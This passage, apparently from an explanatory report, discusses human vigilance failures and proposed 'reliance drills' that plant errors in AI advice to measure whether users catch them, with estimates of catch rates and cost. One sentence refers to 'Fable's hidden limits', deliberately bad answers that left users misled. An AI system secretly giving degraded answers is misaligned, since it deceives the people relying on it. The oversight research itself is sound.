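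Other remedies for missed targets have done worse. Becker and colleagues list several that failed, including forcing a delay before people answer, splitting each image into two halves, and showing people which parts of the image they hadn't looked at. Filming people improved their performance overall but didn't help with rare targets. Asking people which item looks *most* like the target removed the problem completely, but it made them pick something in every image, which would be unworkable at an airport. When researchers added a second question, whether the item really was a target, the problem came back.

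*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test like the fake phishing emails that companies send their own staff. An organisation would secretly put a mistake into an AI's advice and see whether the user noticed. For example, a doctor might receive an AI-written reply to a patient with an error in it, and someone would have to step in before the doctor sent the faulty reply. Users who missed the mistake would at first get only a warning, and might later have to take a course.

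Hunter and colleagues report no trial of drills, and they acknowledge the dangers. A drill could coincide with an emergency, make staff anxious, drive them to use unmonitored chatbots, or teach them to reject good advice. In some settings, such as the control of nuclear weapons, the researchers would allow drills only in training.

Drills and Fable's hidden limits both involve deliberately bad answers. However, staff can know that drills take place, and they learn the truth straight afterwards, while Fable's limits would have left users with the bad answer.

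Even if drills don't make anyone more careful, they let a company estimate what share of errors its staff miss. It can't learn this from real errors alone, because a missed error leaves no record. If it plants 50 errors and staff catch 40, their catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 67% and 89%. The result depends on which errors the company plants. In *EduPanel*, experts caught 55% of planted errors that were four points off the right rating but only 29% of those that were two points off. A company that plants only large errors will therefore overestimate how careful its staff are.

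As a model improves, a company also has to plant more errors to prevent each missed one. Suppose a model makes one error in 100 tasks, and planting four errors per 100 tasks raises the catch rate from 30% to 60%. The company then has to plant about 13 errors to prevent one missed error. If a better model makes one error in 1,000 tasks, and the planting rate and catch rates stay the same, the company has to plant about 133. A hospital pharmacy might still find that worthwhile, because one missed error could kill a patient, but an office that uses a model to draft newsletters wouldn't.
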